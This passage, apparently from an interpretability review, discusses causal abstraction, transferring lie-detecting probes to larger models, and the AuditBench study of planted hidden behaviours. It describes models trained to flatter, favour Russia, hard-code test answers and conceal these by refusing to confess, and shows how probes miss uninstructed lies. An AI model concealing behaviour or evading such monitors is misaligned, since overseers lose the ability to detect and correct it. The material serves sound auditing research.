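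The proof shows only that such a map exists, and a researcher might be unable to learn it from a limited set of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn one for Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses the name.

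When φ was a flexible map, an eight-layer neural network, accuracy on new examples reached 100% for models with random parameters. Those models cannot do the task, so the experiment goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the model solves it. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the flexible map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only when the model had finished training, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

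Flexible maps did not always succeed. In a smaller experiment on the four-object task, one algorithm copied the first object and computed the answer from there. No map matched it more than about half the time, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that a larger φ would have.

### Whether the assumption has to be true

Causal abstraction therefore needs some limit on φ, which amounts to an assumption about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a strict limit may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a loose one makes success meaningless. They know of no principled way to choose between the two. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, where a flexible classifier can learn almost any labelling.

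The linear assumption can be useful without being true of all networks. A linear map has much less capacity to act as a lookup table than a non-linear one, so it is less likely to succeed by accident. In the Pythia experiment, a linear map distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, and this result would be just as informative if the same model encoded other variables non-linearly. A positive finding requires the assumption to hold only for this variable at this layer, and the successful swaps are evidence that it does.

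A negative finding depends more on the background theory than a positive one does. On the four-object task, accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer kept the variables there. With a flexible map, accuracy did not fall. A failed linear search is evidence that a variable is absent only if the network would have encoded that variable linearly. The flexible map's success does not prove that the variable was there, because such a map can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing.

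The assumption also has some support from the way transformers work. Apart from normalisation, each attention layer and MLP begins by multiplying the activation by matrices, so it can use a linearly encoded variable directly, while a non-linearly encoded one requires extra computation first. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained for special tasks do have them. The lack of examples is weak evidence, because most searches have used linear methods, which would miss such a variable.

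A useful restriction to linear maps is not enough to show that the network implements the algorithm, whether linear encoding is general across networks or limited to one variable in one model. If a researcher chose linear maps only because they are simple, a successful match would let her predict the effects of similar swaps. To say that the network implements the algorithm, she also needs evidence that the map found the variable rather than computing it. She can get some of this evidence by running the same procedure on untrained networks and on rival algorithms, and by testing the map on kinds of input she did not use to fit it.

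## What success on tested models says about an untested one

Suppose a laboratory has a procedure for building probes that detect lies. It has tried the procedure on 20 models, using lies it instructed the models to tell, and the probes worked every time. It now wants to use the procedure on a larger model, to find lies the model tells without being instructed to. The laboratory wants a probe because nobody has a list of those lies, which also means it can't check the probe against one.

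If the new model were a random draw from the same population as the other 20, the record would support a definite conclusion. A procedure that fails on a share f of models succeeds 20 times in a row with probability

(1 − f)²⁰

This drops below 5% once f exceeds about 14%, so the laboratory could be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. But the new model is larger than the others and was trained differently, and the lies are of a different kind.

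The three views set different requirements for relying on the laboratory's probes in the new model. On the theory view, the laboratory needs evidence that the procedure's background theory is true of the new model, such as evidence that the model encodes the falsity of its own statements along a direction. The 20 successes matter only as support for that theory. On the context view, the laboratory must know which conditions made the probes work and show that the new model meets them. On the testing view, it should repeat its tests on the new model and limit its claims to the kinds of lie it could test. All three views therefore require facts about the new model, which may be hard to get without a method that already works on it.

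### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Biologists study whether a substance causes cancer in rats because they cannot ethically test it on people. To apply the result to people, they need to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant respects. But if they knew enough about the substance's effects in humans to establish this, they would not need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Trott, who reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, thinks many difficulties in research on language models are also questions about the limits of extrapolation.

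One could assume that results carry over unless there is a known reason to doubt it. Steel objects that the less we know about two cases, the fewer differences between them we know of. The assumption would therefore make extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, as with a newly trained model.

His own solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages at which the two cases are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, which cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them also had more liver cancer, but many of these people had hepatitis B, another cause of the disease. Researchers compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude,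 without tracing the whole process in people, that rats were the better guide to humans.

A late stage is especially useful if every effect has to pass through it. Suppose a cause C leads to an outcome Y through the stages

C → A → B → E → Y

If a change in C still changes E in the new case, any differences at A and B did not block the effect, so the researcher does not need to examine them.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this works better for explaining past effects than for predicting new ones. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so there was human evidence to compare. In his contrasting example, a programme that hands out free bed nets against malaria works in one region, and officials want to know whether it would work in another where nobody has ever had a net. People there might use the nets for fishing, but statistics from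 the region cannot show this before any nets arrive. Handing some out would answer the question but make the evidence from the first region unnecessary. Khosrowi suggests turning to other kinds of evidence, such as asking the residents what they would do with a net.

### Moving a probe to a larger model

Researchers can experiment on a model much more freely than on people, which makes part of Steel's strategy easy to apply. They usually cannot reuse a probe's weights, because a probe with 4,096 weights does not fit activations with 8,192 dimensions. Instead, they carry over the procedure. They fit a new probe to instructed lies in the larger model and expect it to detect other lies too. The chain is

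situation → earlier computation → activation at the chosen layer and token → probe score

The situation can affect the score only through that activation, so the laboratory should compare the models at this stage. It can instruct the larger model to lie about well-known facts and check whether the activations for true and false statements separate as they did in the smaller models. This does not require knowing how the larger model computes its activations. The laboratory should also check whatever is most likely to differ in a larger model, such as the layer where the information appears.

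However, the model's answer does not have to pass through that activation. Attention can bring information to later layers from other token positions, so a model could lie without any sign of it in the activation the probe reads. Uninstructed lies may also produce different activations from instructed ones at the chosen layer, and the laboratory has no labelled examples of uninstructed lies. Khosrowi considers this kind of case hard, and his remedy does not help here, because asking a model whether it would lie does not establish whether it would.

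A probe could miss most uninstructed lies without anyone noticing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probe's scores average 0 for true statements and 3 for instructed lies, and that scores for each kind of statement are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags 93% of instructed lies and 7% of true statements. If uninstructed lies average only 1, it flags 31% of them. When one statement in a thousand is an uninstructed lie and the rest are true, the probe flags 6.70% of all statements, compared with 6.77% if it detected uninstructed lies as well as instructed ones. The laboratory could not tell from the number of flags that the probe was missing more than two-thirds of the uninstructed lies.

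### Longer and unfamiliar inputs

Even on the same model, a probe that has worked well may fail on new inputs. Khosrowi distinguishes three ways two populations can differ. They may contain the same things in different proportions, a factor may have a stronger effect in one than in the other, or the mechanism may be missing from one of them. Different proportions are the easiest to correct for. Calculating the complaint probe's accuracy for different mixes of e-mails and chat messages corrected for them, but it assumed that the probe was still right on 95% of e-mails. If the company replaced its chatbot, that figure could change too, and adjusting for the mix would not reveal the change.

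Longer inputs can cause trouble even if the model encodes the property in exactly the same way. Suppose a probe scores every token and raises an alarm if any score is above a threshold. If it wrongly does so for one harmless token in 10,000, and these errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm on a harmless text of n tokens is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

Suppose a probe flags a text when any token scores above a threshold, and each honest token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The probe would wrongly flag about 1% of honest texts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000, so a probe that looks excellent on short messages would flag most long documents. Averaging the scores could instead cause the probe to miss short lies. A lie of 20 tokens, each scoring 3 points above normal, raises the average over 10,000 tokens by only 0.006. The laboratory can predict both failures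 without a theory of networks, but it has to measure whether longer inputs also change the activations.

The truth probes' reversal on negated statements is one of several published failures on unfamiliar inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite 2021 work in which probes failed when the data changed, and a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoders also failed. They also mention edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question.

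### Which assumptions allow a claim to transfer

Joshi and colleagues attribute the failures of these probes to training data that did not determine which features the probes should rely on. They do not think the failures show that sparse autoencoders are useless.

One recommendation is to start with the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the researcher's question, and then work out which hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish. These hypotheses form an equivalence class, and the evidence supports a claim only if the claim is true under all of them.

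Suppose an activation is h = (s, t), where s is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and t is 1 for film reviews and −1 for restaurant reviews. In the data used for fitting and testing, all the positive reviews are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only sentiment and a probe with weights (0, 1) uses only topic, but both classify every review correctly. On new data with positive and negative reviews of both kinds, the sentiment probe is still always right, while the topic probe is right only half the time. More test data like the original would not show which probe to choose. Claiming that a probe will work on the new reviews therefore requires assuming that sentiment and topic varied separately in the fitting data, which they did not.

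The main advantage Joshi and colleagues claim for their approach is that users can check this assumption before using the probe. The approach tells users what to verify and what kind of failure to expect if the assumption is false. It also gives Joshi and colleagues an answer to the pragmatic researchers at Google DeepMind, who judge methods by success on proxy tasks. They argue that such success is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations under which the method would pass the proxy task but fail at the goal. For example, a probe that detects the instruction to lie would pass every test the laboratory ran on its 20 models.

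The evidence has to establish more for some uses than for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest the following minimum requirements, which they say still need to be tested.

| Use | What the method has to recover |
|---|---|
| Classifying inputs | The concepts up to a linear mixture, which keeps the classes separable |
| Steering | The group of dimensions that contains the concept |
| Editing knowledge | Each element separately |

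A method with a good record as a classifier may therefore be unsuitable for editing, even on the same model.

Causal inference also has formal conditions for when an effect measured in one population will hold in another. Joshi and colleagues want to apply these to edited models, but they leave open whether researchers can use the conditions to predict which prompts an edit will work on before making it. Some of the conditions concern the new population, so the extrapolator's circle is still a problem. But knowing which facts about the new population matter helps, because some of them may be easy to check.

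### Predicting what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues tested whether researchers can make such predictions without first identifying a causal mechanism. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as valid or invalid. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could learn either rule. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as "))((", which are valid under the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

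To predict which rule a network would follow, they examined its attention heads on familiar strings only. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention from the end of the string separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other positions, in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32% of the networks that followed the nesting rule had none.

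Li and colleagues also tried to predict the rule from the training settings alone: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). On randomly chosen networks held back for testing, the AUROC was 0.95 for the settings and 0.85 for the hierarchical heads. When all the held-back networks shared a number of layers and a weight decay that the predictor had not seen, it fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads. The settings were unlikely to predict well in this second test, because only the number of heads per layer still varied within each group, and it made no significant difference to the rule. The test does show that internal signs can distinguish networks that can't be told apart by their training settings.

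The researchers then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, to see whether the networks needed the pattern. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, networks whose heads consistently attended to the offending positions became worse at the nesting rule, while networks with another type of hierarchical head, whose target depended on the last bracket, became better at it. Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can predict a rule even while it interferes with the rule. But when they sorted the heads by familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, removing the pattern tended to make networks of both types worse, which weakens the case for separating prediction from causation.

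A clearer case is a second experiment, in which 79 small language models turned statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that simply moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't" instead. Of the models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% used the correct rule on unfamiliar ones, and spreading the head's attention evenly made almost no difference. But the reported figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models used the correct rule, so the presence of such a head only modestly helped predict which models would use it.

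The effects of interventions on familiar data also poorly predicted their effects on unfamiliar data. In the bracket networks, spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Testing outputs on familiar strings could be equally misleading. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 classified unfamiliar strings by their first bracket, although none did so on familiar strings.

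Li and colleagues looked for hierarchical heads because they expected networks that follow a nesting rule to represent nesting. Their predictions did not require the stronger theory that these heads carry out the rule. This counts against the claim that a method needs a correct causal theory to predict well, though Boyd could reply that the weaker expectation was approximately true and explains the success. Causal evidence may still improve predictions. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role predicted a model's errors on unfamiliar data better than features without one.

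The predictions also depended on the new networks being the same kind as the old ones. Li and colleagues could check this because they had hundreds of small networks and knew the possible rules, whereas a laboratory with one very large model has neither advantage.

### Finding behaviours planted in a large model

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on larger models with an investigator that did not know which behaviour had been planted. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on conversations that displayed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either with examples of good replies alone or with KTO, a method that also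 penalises confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals.

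The five tools that did use internals were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate across all five.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | 6.7 points higher |
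| Conversations | Examples | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Someone who had tested these tools only on the first row's models would have expected them to help on the rest. Every row used the same behaviours and the same original model, so the difference must come from the training. This supports the context view, although Sheshadri and colleagues chose settings such as steering strength using 12 models, all from the first two rows. Settings chosen using the KTO models might have improved the results there.

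There were also large differences between tools that the average doesn't show. Activation oracles and one kind of steering each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The other kind of steering, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed up on these false admissions.

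A tool can also find useful evidence that the agent fails to use. One model had learned to write programs that contained the answers to specific test cases instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. On a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. These success rates therefore measure a tool together with its user, and a more capable investigator might succeed more often with the same tool.

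Narrow training may also explain more generally why some of the models were easier to audit. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of data leaves traces in its activations that fairly simple methods can read. If the internal tools rely on these traces, they should do worse on behaviours that develop gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. They say that nobody knows which of the four kinds of training is most like the training future models will receive, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

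The laboratory with the lie-detecting probe could follow this advice by planting lies in copies of its new model in several different ways. If the probe detected only the lies planted in one of these ways, that would suggest it detects traces of that kind of training. Detecting the lies in all the copies would be better evidence for the probe, especially if the methods left very different traces in the activations. But the laboratory would still have to judge whether lies that nobody planted resemble the planted ones.
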